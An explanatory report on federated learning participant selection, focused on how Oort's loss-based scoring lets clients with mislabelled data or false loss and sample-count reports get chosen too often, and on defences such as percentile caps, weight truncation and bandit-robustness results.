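# Defending participant selection in federated learning against clients that report inflated training loss

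## Why do some federated learning systems choose clients by their training loss?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they are, such as on phones, cameras and hospital computers. A server sends the current model to the devices or organisations that hold the data (the clients), each client trains the model on its own data, and the server combines the results into a better shared model. Google, for example, trains language models for its Gboard keyboard this way, over weeks and across 1.5 million devices.

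A server usually has far more clients than it can use at once, so it has to choose among them. The simplest method is to draw clients uniformly at random. Some systems instead favour clients that report a high training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels in a client's data. The idea is that the model has most to learn where it is doing worst. *Oort* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known system of this kind, also called Oort.

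The server never sees the data behind a client's reported loss. A client with mislabelled data reports a high loss in good faith, and a dishonest client can make one up, so a server that selects by loss may select both too often. A defence against this is worth having only if it preserves the benefit of selecting by loss, so this report explains that benefit first.

### One round of training

*Pisces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard training cycle, called a round. The server picks some of the online clients and sends them the current model. These participants train it for a number of steps on their own data and send back updates, which are either the new weights or the changes to them. The server waits for the updates, combines them, and starts the next round. A typical training run has hundreds of participants per round and hundreds of rounds of a few minutes each,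 so it takes several days.

Using every client in every round is impractical because many are offline at any given moment and the slow ones delay the rest. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a server using FedAvg, the standard algorithm with random selection, sat idle for 33% to 57% of the training time while it waited for the slowest participants. When Lai and colleagues varied the number of participants per round, they found that large groups added little and could lengthen the rounds, because a large group is more likely to contain a very slow device. To avoid waiting for slow devices, servers commonly invite more clients than they need. In most of the Oort experiments, the server invited 130 and used the first 100 to finish.

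Clients also differ in the data they hold. A camera's images depend on where it is installed, and one person's phone may store many times as much text as another's. Lai and colleagues measured four real datasets of speech, images and online posts and found that both the amount and the mix of data differed greatly between clients. Computing speed and network bandwidth each varied by an order of magnitude across hundreds of mobile phones.

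Uniform random selection ignores all of this. *VARS-FL* (2026) gives the example of a system with 100 clients and 10 places per round, where a client has a 10% chance of taking part in any round even if its data are rare and important. To measure the effect of random selection, Lai and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 random participants per round out of more than 14,000 clients. They compared the result with an idealised case in which the same images were spread evenly across 100 clients that all trained in every round. Random selection needed more rounds and ended with lower accuracy, even with training methods designed for uneven data.

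According to *HeteRo-Select* (2025), one early method chose clients that could meet a time budget, power-of-choice preferred clients with a high loss, and Oort later combined both criteria. Random selection is still the most likely choice in practice, according to a survey by Lei Fu and colleagues cited in *Random Client Selection on Contrastive Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), because the alternatives are more complex and their experimental results don't guarantee how they will perform in real deployments.

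### From large gradients to high losses

The argument for choosing clients by loss comes from importance sampling, which means training on some samples more often than others. Importance sampling builds on stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. At each step, the computer picks a sample, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weights change), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Samples that the model already handles well have gradients near zero, so computing them is mostly wasted effort.

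Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, make this exact. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at step $t$, $\theta^*$ the best possible weights, $\eta$ the step size and $G$ the gradient of the sampled item, multiplied by a correcting weight. The expected progress in one step, which is the fall in squared distance to $\theta^*$, is

$$S = 2\eta(\theta_t-\theta^*)^{\top}\mathbb{E}[G]\;-\;\eta^2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[G]\rVert^2\;-\;\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbb{V}[G]).$$

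If each of $N$ samples has probability $p_i$ of selection, a correcting weight of $1/(Np_i)$ keeps the average step $\mathbb{E}[G]$ the same for any probabilities, so the first two terms stay constant. Only the last term, the variance of the steps, depends on how the computer samples. It is smallest when each sample's probability is proportional to the size (norm) of its gradient.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and two training samples, with gradients 1 and 3. Under uniform sampling, the step is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the average is 2. If we instead draw the second sample three times as often as the first, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and we multiply the gradients by 2 and 2/3 to correct for the unequal sampling. Every step then equals 2, which removes the noise without changing the average.

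Lai and colleagues extend the argument from samples to clients. Ideally, a system would choose client $i$, which holds the set of samples $B_i$, with probability proportional to $|B_i|\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k\in B_i}\lVert\nabla f(k)\rVert^2}$, where $|B_i|$ is the number of samples and $\nabla f(k)$ is the gradient for sample $k$. In practice this takes too much computation. Training software computes one gradient for a whole batch of samples, so finding each sample's gradient norm would need an extra pass over the data, and the norms would be out of date as soon as the model changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Katharopoulos and Fleuret found sampling by gradient norm more than 100 times slower than sampling by loss. Ordinary training already computes each sample's loss, so using it adds almost no computation.

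So Oort uses loss in place of gradient size. This substitution is supported by a theorem from the same 2017 paper that there are constants $K>0$ and $C$, with $C$ below the largest gradient norm in the data, such that every sample's gradient norm is at most its loss divided by $K$, plus $C$. A sample with low loss therefore cannot have one of the very largest gradients, but high loss does not guarantee a large gradient.

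Katharopoulos and Fleuret later found that loss was a rather poor substitute for the gradient norm. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and periodically compared sampling probabilities computed from the loss with the ideal ones, computed from gradient norms. The two agreed only where gradients were very small. Sampling high-loss images increased the variance, especially early in training. Sampling by loss also slowed training on handwritten digits, which the network read one pixel at a time. It did help on CIFAR-10, an easier image set, when the losses were up to date and the sampling did not start too early.

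The theoretical appendix of the Oort paper presents sampling by loss more favorably, partly because of a mistaken citation. It credits the 2018 paper with showing that sampling by loss reduces variance about as well as sampling by gradient norm. That finding comes from the 2017 paper, and the 2018 experiments mostly suggest the opposite. The derivation also needs the correcting weight $1/(Np_i)$, but Oort's published algorithm doesn't include it. The algorithm returns a list of participants and leaves the rest to the surrounding software. Importance sampling is therefore better read as the inspiration for Oort than as a proof that it works, and the real evidence for Oort comes from experiments.

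*VARS-FL* adds an objection specific to federated learning. A client's loss may be high because its data differ from everyone else's. *VARS-FL* argues that such a loss shows that the client's data are hard to fit, which does not necessarily mean that training on them improves the shared model.

### Oort's score

Oort ranks clients by a utility, a score with one factor for data and one for speed. The data factor, which Lai and colleagues call statistical utility, is

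$$U(i) = |B_i|\sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k\in B_i}\mathrm{Loss}(k)^2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Loss}(k)$ is the training loss on sample $k$. The score is the number of samples times the root mean square of their losses. This is the previous formula for ideal importance, with losses in place of gradient norms.

A client with 100 samples, each with a loss of 1, has a root mean square loss of 1 and scores 100. A second client also has 100 samples, 50 with a loss of 0 and 50 with a loss of 2. Its average loss is the same, but its mean squared loss is 2, so it scores $100\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 141. Squaring therefore favours clients on which the model does very badly on some samples over clients on which it is mildly wrong on all of them. The score also grows with the number of samples, so a client with 200 samples, each with a loss of 1, would score 200. Because the score is proportional to the losses,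 a client that multiplies every loss by ten multiplies its score by ten.

The full utility penalises slow clients:

$$\mathrm{Util}(i) = U(i)\times\left(\frac{T}{t_i}\right)^{\mathbb{1}(T<t_i)\times\alpha}.$$

$T$ is the preferred duration of a round and $t_i$ is the time client $i$ needs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(T<t_i)$ equals 1 if the client is slower than preferred and 0 otherwise, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=2$, the value in the Oort experiments, taking twice the preferred time divides a client's score by four, which would lower the second client's score above from 141 to about 35. Finishing early doesn't raise a client's score, because the round lasts until the slower participants are done.

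The client computes the sum itself and sends the server only the total. This protects privacy, since the server learns neither the data nor the losses of individual samples, and clients can add noise to the total for more protection. However, the formula gives the server no way to check the total. *Enhancing Federated Learning Privacy with QUBO* (2025) notes that the method assumes clients report honestly.

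The reported loss is also usually out of date. *EvoCSFL* (2026) classes Oort among the methods that rely on a client's past performance rather than running a short trial on clients before each selection. This avoids the trial, but the server then ranks each client by its loss from the last round it joined, measured on an older version of the model.

### How Oort fills a round

At the start of each round, the server uses the losses and training times from the previous round to update the scores of the clients that took part. If the total statistical utility of the last 20 rounds is below that of the 20 before, the server also lengthens $T$ by a fixed amount so that slower clients can be chosen again. It does this because losses shrink as the model improves, and a server that chose only fast clients throughout would run out of fast clients whose data could still improve the model.

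The server then favors clients that have not trained lately by adding a bonus of $\sqrt{0.1\log R/L(i)}$ to the score of each client $i$, where $R$ is the current round and $L(i)$ is the last round in which the client took part. In round 100, with natural logarithms, a client last used in round 90 gets about 0.07 and one last used in round 5 gets about 0.30. These amounts are negligible next to raw scores of 100 or 141, so the bonus can matter only if the server first rescales the scores to something near 1. The published pseudocode does not show this step. After adding the bonus, the server applies the speed penalty.

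The server then selects $K$ participants. It reserves a share $\varepsilon$ of the places for clients that have never trained (exploration) and fills the remaining $(1-\varepsilon)K$ by utility. To fill the utility places, it draws at random from the clients near or above the cut-off score, and those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Clients that have never trained have no loss to compare, so the server favours those it expects to be fast.

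In the Oort experiments, the exploration share starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 2% a round until it reaches about 0.2. With 100 places per round, about 90 go to newcomers at first. Clients chosen by utility fill most of the places only after about 30 rounds, and the exploration share stops shrinking after about 75. Reporting a high loss therefore does little to improve a client's chance of selection early in training, but helps much more later.

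Implementations of Oort can differ in detail. FedScale, an open-source platform for federated learning experiments that offers both Oort and a random selector, chooses all the clients for the first round at random. It also gives each client a starting score equal to its number of samples, capped at the number the client can process in one round.

Three parts of the design defend against corrupted clients (those with noisy or mislabelled data) and misreporting clients (those that send a false loss). The server caps every reported utility, draws at random from the pool of high-utility clients, and stops selecting a client by utility once it has picked that client more than a set number of times.

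### The speed gains that a defence must preserve

*Oort* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, the version presented at the systems conference OSDI) reports as its main result that Oort reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than existing ways of choosing participants and improved final accuracy by 1.3% to 9.8%. The comparison was with random selection, under two training methods for uneven data called Prox and YoGi. The target was the best accuracy that Prox reached with random selection. The experiments were simulations in which 68 graphics processors stood in for the clients, with speeds and availability drawn from measurements of real phones.

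The gains varied a great deal with the task, and so did their source.

| Task and training method | Fewer rounds | Shorter rounds | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (OpenImage, ShuffleNet model), Prox | 4.8× | 2.9× | 14.1× |
| Images (OpenImage, ShuffleNet model), YoGi | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| Next-word prediction (Reddit), Prox | 1.3× | 6.4× | 8.4× |
| Next-word prediction (Reddit), YoGi | 1.5× | 4.9× | 7.3× |
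| Speech commands, Prox | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.2× |

Better data should reduce the number of rounds, while faster devices shorten each round. On Reddit, most of the gain came from speed. A defence that weakened the ranking by loss but kept the speed penalty might therefore lose little of the gain on Reddit and much of it on the images. This split is only rough, because both factors affect the same choice. On speech, with only 2,618 clients to choose from, there was little gain to lose.

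In one test, which trained ShuffleNet on OpenImage with the YoGi optimizer, random selection took 36.3 simulated hours to reach the target and ended at 57.3% accuracy. Oort took 5.8 hours and ended at 64.2%. Lai and colleagues then replaced Oort's utility with a score that favours the least-used clients, so that everyone trains about equally often. The time rose to 30.1 hours and the final accuracy fell to 57.2%. Nearly all of Oort's benefit therefore depended on using some clients much more than others, which is also what a client exploits when it inflates its loss.

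These results are from 2021 and compare Oort with the baselines of the time. Later work has found settings where it does worse. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) criticises Oort for favouring fast clients early in training and missing those that are only briefly available. Jiang and colleagues ran a small test with 20 clients, five per round, in which the slow clients held more and better-balanced data. With the usual penalty exponent of 2, Oort took 49.1 minutes to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST, against 18.0 for random selection. With the exponent at zero, which left only the data factor, Oort took 15.2 minutes, so the speed penalty had caused the slowdown and choosing by loss alone was slightly faster than random selection.

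## How do noisy or dishonest clients get chosen too often?

Oort gives a client a high score when it reports a high loss, whether the model is weak on that client's data, the data are wrong, or the client has invented the number. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) argues that client selection in general opens a new vulnerability, because malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more attractive to the server. It gives the example of a rule that favours clients whose updates change the model least. An attacker can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in very small steps, and the server will then favour the attacker's updates over honest ones.

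### What can raise a client's score

Wrong labels sharply raise a client's training loss. Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for each sample, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the label in the data. A good model might give a correct label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, and a wrong label a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Because Oort squares the losses, a few wrong labels can dominate the score. A client with 100 correct labels, each with a loss of 0.1, scores 10. If 20 of those labels are wrong, it scores about 309. Such errors are common. *FedNaWi* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that found more than 30% of labels wrong in existing datasets.

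Noisy inputs, such as blurred photos, can raise the loss even when the labels are right. If blur makes the model assign a probability of 0.1 to each of ten categories, the loss is 2.3. That is well below the 6.9 when the model is confident and the label is wrong, so clients with noisy inputs may be chosen less often than clients with wrong labels. But noisy inputs can reduce accuracy just as much. Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of label error and three kinds of degraded input on CIFAR-10, with faulty data on 30% of the clients and random selection. When the mix of categories was similar across clients, accuracy was 81% with clean data, 77% with randomly changed labels and 76% with Gaussian noise in the images.

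A dishonest client can report any loss it likes, even if its data is good. It can also deliberately mislabel some of its own samples and truthfully report the resulting loss, which a check for false reports would not detect. The client may want to get a harmful update into the model or, where the system rewards participation, may simply want the reward.

A client can also raise its Oort score by overstating its sample count. If it holds 100 samples and claims 1,000, its score is multiplied by ten. The false count can also affect the model directly, because the standard averaging formula weights each update by its client's number of samples. If 100 participants each hold 100 samples and one of them claims 1,000, its update gets about 9% of the weight instead of 1%.

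A client gains less by lying about its speed than about its loss. Oort's server measures how long each client takes. Lai and colleagues note that a client can hide its exact speed by reporting late, but this cannot raise its score. A client could look faster by skipping part of the training. But the speed factor never exceeds 1, so with the usual exponent of 2, a client that takes twice the preferred time could at most quadruple its score. Clients that have never trained have more room to lie, because the server has to guess their speed, for instance from the device model. Other systems are more exposed. According to Németh and colleagues, FedCS asks each client to estimate its own training time and selects only those below a threshold, so a false estimate can be enough to get a client selected.

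### Hard data and bad data can have the same loss

Suppose a model that identifies birds has been trained on few photos of kingfishers. One client has 100 correctly labelled photos of kingfishers, which would teach the model to recognise them. Another has 100 photos of sparrows mislabelled as kingfishers, which would teach the model to call sparrows kingfishers. If the model gives the label "kingfisher" a probability of 0.05 on every photo, the loss per photo is 3.0 and both clients score about 300.

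Seeing the loss on every photo would not help the server, because the two lists of losses are identical. The difference is whether the labels are right, which the server cannot check because it cannot look at the photos. Zhu and colleagues say this lack of access makes a client's data quality hard to infer, and they add a small set of trusted data on the server to help.

The way a client's loss changes over time is weak evidence of whether its labels are wrong. The loss on the kingfishers should fall as the model learns to recognise them, while the loss on the mislabelled sparrows should stay high, or even rise as the model gets better at recognising sparrows. But some correctly labelled data also stay hard, such as photos of two species that look almost alike. The server also has few chances to compare a client's losses. In the OpenImage tests, with 14,477 clients and 100 places per round,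 the average client would be selected fewer than four times in 500 rounds. Meanwhile, the losses of clients with good data fall, so a server that selects by loss increasingly favours the mislabelled client as training goes on.

The server also cannot safely exclude every client with a high loss. Clients with unusual data are likely to have high losses, and a model that never trains on them cannot learn from data that only they have. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy with clean data was 81% when clients had similar mixes of categories, but only 32% when the mixes differed sharply. With similar mixes, the seven kinds of faulty data reduced accuracy by only two to five percentage points.

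### What the server observes for itself

Oort's current code relies on clients to report their own utility honestly. SymbioticLab, the research group behind Oort, no longer maintains the original repository and has merged Oort into FedScale. At the end of a round, each client sends FedScale's server its updated weights, a utility, a separate loss figure, the number of samples it trained on and the time it took. The server passes the utility to the Oort selector without recomputing it. It also takes the square root of the loss figure, but discards the result before it reaches the selector. The server could check whether the utility, loss and sample count roughly agree, but this would miss a client that falsifies all three consistently.

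| Quantity | Where FedScale's server gets it | What a false value could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Utility after training | The client's report | Any score, unless the selector limits it |
| Number of samples | The client's report when it registers | A higher starting score, up to a limit, and a way past any minimum size |
| Time taken | Device profiles in simulation; a constant in deployment | Nothing, because the server ignores the time that the client reports |
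| Model update | The client | Influence over the shared model |

*FedScale* (2021), the paper that introduced the platform, explains that the device profiles come from measurements of real phones and other mobile devices. Simulated clients therefore cannot lie about their speed. In deployment mode, the server records the same duration for every client after each round, so it cannot use these records to tell fast clients from slow ones.

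One false report can also raise the scores of honest clients. In simulation, when clients finish too late to be used, the server gives them the average utility that the others reported. Suppose 99 participants report a utility of 100 and one reports a million. The server then submits the average, 10,099, as the score of every slow client, which is about a hundred times what an honest report would probably have been. It computes this average from the raw reports, before the selector can cap them. In deployment mode, the same code lists every participant as slow, so the server submits each participant's own utility and then submits the average for all of them. If the selector keeps the latest value, everyone in the round ends up with the same inflated score.

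Oort lets clients add random noise to their reports for privacy, so a server cannot treat every implausible number as a lie. Lai and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation of up to five times the average true utility. If that average is 100, the standard deviation is 500, and about one honest report in six is more than 500 too high.

### Measuring over-selection

The over-selection factor is a group's share of participants divided by its share of all clients:

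$$F = \frac{m/K}{n/N}.$$

Here $m$ of the $K$ participants and $n$ of all $N$ clients belong to the group. If noisy clients make up 20% of all clients and 30% of participants, their factor is 1.5. Uniform random selection gives every group a factor of 1 on average.

Guided selection is meant to use some clients more than others, so a factor above 1 does not by itself show a problem. The kingfisher client, for example, should have a high factor. Whether a group's high factor is a problem depends on how much of it comes from bad data or false reports, and on what the group's members do with the extra places.

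### From extra places to harm

A false report only gets a client into the round. If the client then trains honestly on good data, its update may still be useful. But the client takes the place of one whose data the model needs more, so training may take longer. If a small group keeps getting selected this way, the model also trains repeatedly on the same limited data.

Clients with faulty data can slow training and still be worth including. Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on clients that each held two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, with 16.5% of all labels wrong. The errors lowered the best accuracy from about 48% to 44%, and reaching 44% took at least 200 rounds instead of fewer than 50. Using only the clients without errors sped up training at first, but after about 100 rounds accuracy began to drop and fell below that of the run with all clients. Zhu and colleagues suspect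 that the model had overfitted, learning the details of a small dataset too closely. On speech commands, excluding the noisy clients made no significant difference.

The proportion of noisy clients also matters. In another of their tests, where clients had more similar data, excluding noisy clients gave a clear advantage only when they made up more than 30% of the total. All these runs drew clients at random, so noisy clients took part roughly in proportion to their numbers. Guided selection can change that. If 20% of clients are noisy and their over-selection factor is 2.5, they make up half of the participants, so a level of noise that was tolerable under random selection could become harmful.

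The damage can be greatest when a misreporting client also sends malicious updates, because selecting it too often increases the number of those updates. FedScale's default averaging gives each participant equal weight regardless of its sample count, so a group's share of the selected participants is also its share of the average.

### An undefended server

In this example, a server has already tried 10,000 clients, including 100 (1%) that misreport. Each round has 100 places. The server fills 80 by utility and keeps 20 for clients it has never tried, which is Oort's usual split late in training. All clients are equally fast, and clients that have not trained lately get no bonus, so only the reported loss and amount of data affect the ranking. Trying 10,000 clients would take about 400 rounds under the exploration schedule from the Oort experiments, so this is a late stage of a long run.

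If the server drew at random from the 10,000 clients it has tried, the 100 that misreport would fill 0.8 of the 80 utility places on average. If all 100 report an enormous utility and the server takes the highest scores, they fill all 80. The over-selection factor among the utility places is then 100% divided by 1%, or 100. For the whole round it is about 80, assuming that 1% of the untried clients also misreport.

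A false claim only has to exceed the highest honest score. A larger one has no additional effect, because the server uses only the order of the scores. A single claim can also keep a client in contention. After the client trains once, usually in an exploration slot, the server keeps its last reported utility until it trains again.

The factor alone can mislead about how much control a group has. If only 10 of 10,000 clients misreported, all 10 would be selected in every round, giving a factor of 125 among the utility places, but they would fill just 10 of the 80. If 1,000 misreported, they would fill all 80, but the factor would fall to 10. With 100 misreporting clients, equal averaging gives them about 80% of the weight in each new version of the model, compared with about 1% under random selection.

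## What does capping reported utility achieve?

Oort caps reported utilities. Lai and colleagues suggest setting the cap at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the reported utilities do not exceed. The server finds this value and lowers every higher utility to it. Suppose 19 clients report 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 190, and a twentieth reports a million. The 95th percentile is 190, so the server lowers the million to 190 and leaves the other utilities unchanged.

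In Oort's pseudocode, the server applies the cap when it takes in the previous round's reports, before it adds the bonus for clients that have not trained lately and penalises slow ones. The cap therefore limits only the part of the score that comes from loss and sample count. The slowness penalty then cuts an honest client's score to a quarter if it takes twice the preferred time, but does not reduce the capped score of a fast client that misreports.

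Capping this early also protects the rule that sets the preferred round time. Oort lengthens that time when the total utility of the last 20 rounds is below that of the 20 before. Suppose 100 participants per round each report a utility of 100, for a total of 200,000 over 20 rounds. If one of them instead reported a million, that report would dominate the total. The server would not lengthen the preferred time for 20 rounds, and would then lengthen it in each of the next 20. With a cap of 300, the same report would raise the total by only 200.

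### From 80 places to 16

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 scored clients report an enormous utility and fill all 80 places that the server awards by utility. With a cap at the 95th percentile, the top 500 clients (the 100 that misreport and 400 honest ones) all get the same score. If the server breaks the tie at random, each has a 16% chance of a place, so the misreporting clients take 16 of the 80 on average. Their over-selection factor among these places falls from 100 to 20. If the server averages all updates equally, their weight in the new model falls from about 80% to about 16%.

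Even with a cap, a false report still gains a client a lot. A misreporting client whose true score is near the bottom has the same chance of being selected as the honest client with the highest loss. It doesn't need to guess the cap, because the server lowers excessive reports to the cap instead of rejecting them.

The cap also has no effect on selection unless more clients tie at the top than there are places. With 1,000 scored clients instead of 10,000, only 50 would tie at the top, and all 50 would fit in the 80 places, including all 10 that misreport. With 80 places, the cap can keep misreporting clients out only if the server has scored more than 1,600 clients.

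These figures come from arithmetic. Lai and colleagues tested Oort's defences together and did not report a test of the cap alone.

### The 5% breaking point

Let $\beta$ be the share of scored clients that misreport and $q$ the share above the chosen percentile, so $q=0.05$ for the 95th. Suppose every false report is higher than every honest one. As long as $\beta<q$ and the tied group is larger than the number of places, misreporting clients make up $\beta/q$ of that group and take the same share of the places:

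$$\text{share of places}=\frac{\beta}{q},\qquad F=\frac{\beta/q}{\beta}=\frac{1}{q}=20.$$

The over-selection factor stays at 20, but misreporting clients take more of the utility places as their number grows, because each additional false report pushes an honest client out of the top 5%. They take 20% of these places when they are 1% of scored clients, 50% at 2.5% and 80% at 4%.

If more than 5% of scored clients misreport, the 95th percentile can itself be a false value. For example, if 600 of the 10,000 clients report a utility of a million, the cap is also a million and lowers none of their values. The 600 then fill all 80 utility places, just as they would without a cap. The cap's protection weakens gradually before that point, and misreporting clients already hold nearly all the places when their share reaches 5%. The cap keeps them below half of the places only if they make up less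 than 2.5% of scored clients.

A cap at the 95th percentile lowers only the top 5% of scores, and honest clients can have inflated scores too. If 20% of clients have mislabelled data and report higher losses than everyone else, the 95th percentile falls among their losses. The cap then evens out the scores of the worst-affected clients but doesn't give any of their places to clients with good labels.

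The server also needs to compute the percentile from the scores of all the clients it has tried, including those it has not selected recently. In the capped example, misreporting clients are only 1% of scored clients but about 16% of each round's participants, so the 95th percentile of the latest round's reports alone would be a false value.

A few false reports can inflate the stored scores of many honest clients. In FedScale's simulation mode, a single false report of a million inflates the score of every client that finishes late in that round. If every round has one such report and 30 honest clients finish late, different ones each time, then after 17 rounds 510 honest clients have inflated scores, which is more than 5% of a population of 10,000. A selector that stored these scores uncapped and then took their 95th percentile would get an inflated value, even if very few clients had lied.

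Noise that clients add for privacy weakens the cap in a different way. If every true utility is 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 500, the largest that Lai and colleagues tested, a cap at the 95th percentile is about 920. A client that claims a utility of a million always reaches this cap, while an honest client reaches it only about one time in 20, when its noise is large.

### Lower caps and clients with rare data

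Capping at a lower percentile tolerates more false reports and leaves misreporting clients with fewer places, because more clients get the same score. This also removes the preference for honest clients with unusual data. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 clients hold correctly labelled photos of kingfishers, which the model handles badly, and have the highest true scores. The table shows how many of the 80 utility places each group gets on average when 100 other clients misreport.

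| Cap | Clients tied at the top | False reports that defeat it | Places for the 100 misreporting clients | Places for the 20 kingfisher clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 80 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 5% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 90th percentile | 1,000 | 10% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 75th percentile | 2,500 | 25% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Median | 5,000 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Uniform random selection | 10,000 | Not applicable | 0.8 | 0.2 |

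If nobody misreports, a cap at the 95th percentile hurts the kingfisher clients, reducing the number selected in each round from all 20 to about three. If 100 clients misreport, the same cap helps them, raising the number from zero to about three.

The median is the most robust percentile in the table, but capping there removes most of the effect of guided selection. A client with the highest possible score is only twice as likely to get a place as it would be under uniform random selection. Lai and colleagues found that Oort lost nearly all its advantage when they made every client train about equally often, so a cap this low would probably remove much of that advantage too.

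Capping reported utility at a multiple of the median is a possible compromise. False reports cannot move the median far until they approach half of the total, and a multiple such as three still lets the server rank honest clients between the median and the cap. Suppose 4% of honest clients score more than three times the median. If 100 clients misreport, about 400 honest clients tie with them at the cap, and the misreporting clients again take about 16 places. If 600 misreport, a cap at the 95th percentile has no effect, but the median-based cap still leaves about 376 honest clients in the tie. The misreporting clients then take about 49 places instead of 80, ignoring the slight rise in the median.

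How well this cap works depends on how widely honest scores vary. If no honest client reaches three times the median, only the clients that make enormous claims are at the cap, and they rank above every honest client. Then 100 misreporting clients fill all 80 places, which is worse than with the 95th percentile. Under any cap, honest clients gain only if enough of them reach it.

The same problem affects a fixed cap. In TensorFlow Federated, a software library for federated learning, the limit on the size of model updates can be a constant or an estimate that adapts to what clients send, such as a quantile, according to the *clipping factory* documentation. False reports cannot change a constant cap on utility, but honest losses fall during training, so the cap would eventually sit above every honest score and leave the misreporting clients ranked highest.

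Another option is to detect outlying reports. *Client Selection Algorithms*, in the documentation for the federated learning framework Plato, describes how Jiang and colleagues' system, Pisces, does this with DBSCAN. DBSCAN groups points that have many close neighbours and marks isolated points as outliers. It could flag a single claim of a million, which a cap would only lower. But if 100 clients all claimed a million, DBSCAN could treat them as a normal group because their reports would be close together. Plato's example leaves outlier detection off by default.

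### False sample counts

Oort multiplies a client's typical loss by its number of samples, so a utility cap limits the effect of both on the ranking. The cap does not apply to aggregation, so if the server weights updates by sample count, a client that gets one of the 16 places can still dominate the average by claiming ten million samples.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposes a separate cap for this. ("Byzantine" clients may send anything, including malicious data.) The server lowers every declared count above a limit $U$ to $U$. It assumes that at most a share $\alpha$ of clients could be malicious, and allows them at most a share $\alpha^*$ of the total weight. It therefore sets $U$ to the highest value at which the $\alpha$ share of clients with the largest counts holds no more than $\alpha^*$ of the weight.

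For example, nine clients each hold 100 samples and a tenth claims 10,000, which gives it 92% of the weight. Suppose the server assumes that one client in ten could be malicious and allows it 20% of the weight. The limit must satisfy

$$\frac{U}{900+U}\le 0.2,$$

so $U=225$. The tenth client's count falls to 225 and the others keep theirs. Unlike a percentile, this limit directly controls how much influence the suspect clients can have. It still depends on a guess: if the true share of malicious clients is higher than $\alpha$, their weight can exceed $\alpha^*$.

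A more cautious guess at $\alpha$ lowers the limit, which can make training slower and less accurate. When the server has no good estimate, Portnoy and colleagues suggest plotting the limit for each possible value of $\alpha$ and choosing from the curve. They also show how to check a limit on a random sample when there are too many clients to examine, though this check has a small chance of error.

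This protection reduces the influence of honest clients with a lot of data. If the tenth client really held 10,000 samples, it would have 92% of the data but only 20% of the influence. Portnoy and colleagues derive a bound on how far truncation shifts the goal of training. The goal shifts because clients above the limit lose weight and clients below it gain weight. This shift disappears as the limit rises, so they choose the highest limit that meets the safety condition.

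They tested the method on two tasks, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and recognising handwritten digits, with data split very unevenly between clients. In one attack, a single client claimed to have ten million samples. The clients in the digit task held a total of 60,000 training images, so the false count gave that client more than 99% of the weight. In another attack, 10% of the clients claimed to have a million samples each. Some attackers sent back the server's model with the sign of every parameter reversed, and in the digit task others trained on wrong labels.

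When the server used the declared counts unchecked, even one attacker quickly ruined the model. Replacing the ordinary average with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, did not help, because both methods also used the false counts as weights. Truncating the counts and using either method kept the model accurate even when 10% of clients attacked. Without attackers, truncation did about as well as using the full counts, while ignoring the counts reduced accuracy.

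The truncation in these tests allowed suspect clients up to 50% of the weight. That limit suits a weighted median, which a group with less than half the weight cannot control. A server that uses Oort with ordinary averaging would need a much lower $\alpha^*$, or could give every participant equal weight, as FedScale does by default.

FedScale limits a client's starting score to a value that depends only on the server's settings, so false reports cannot raise the limit. For 20 training steps with 32 samples each, it would be 640. The server can also refuse clients that declare more than a set maximum. Neither limit applies to the utility that the client reports after training.

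### Does bandit theory offer any protection?

Lai and colleagues describe client selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The decision-maker has to balance trying new options against returning to those that have given high rewards. In Oort, the options are the clients and the reward is the utility.

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies options that inflate their own rewards to get chosen more often. The motivating example is a restaurant that offers discounts to get better reviews on a recommendation site. The site receives only the inflated reward, just as Oort's server receives only the reported utility. Each option has a limited total budget for inflation, because a restaurant cannot give discounts forever.

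They analyse three common algorithms. UCB picks the option with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. ε-greedy usually picks the highest average and sometimes picks at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each option and picks the highest draw. The measure of failure is regret, the true reward lost by not always choosing the best option. For all three, regret over $T$ choices among $A$ options grows no faster than

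$$\max\{B,\;A\ln T\},$$

where $B$ is the total inflation budget. If $B$ grows more slowly than $T$, the share of choices wasted on worse options shrinks towards zero.

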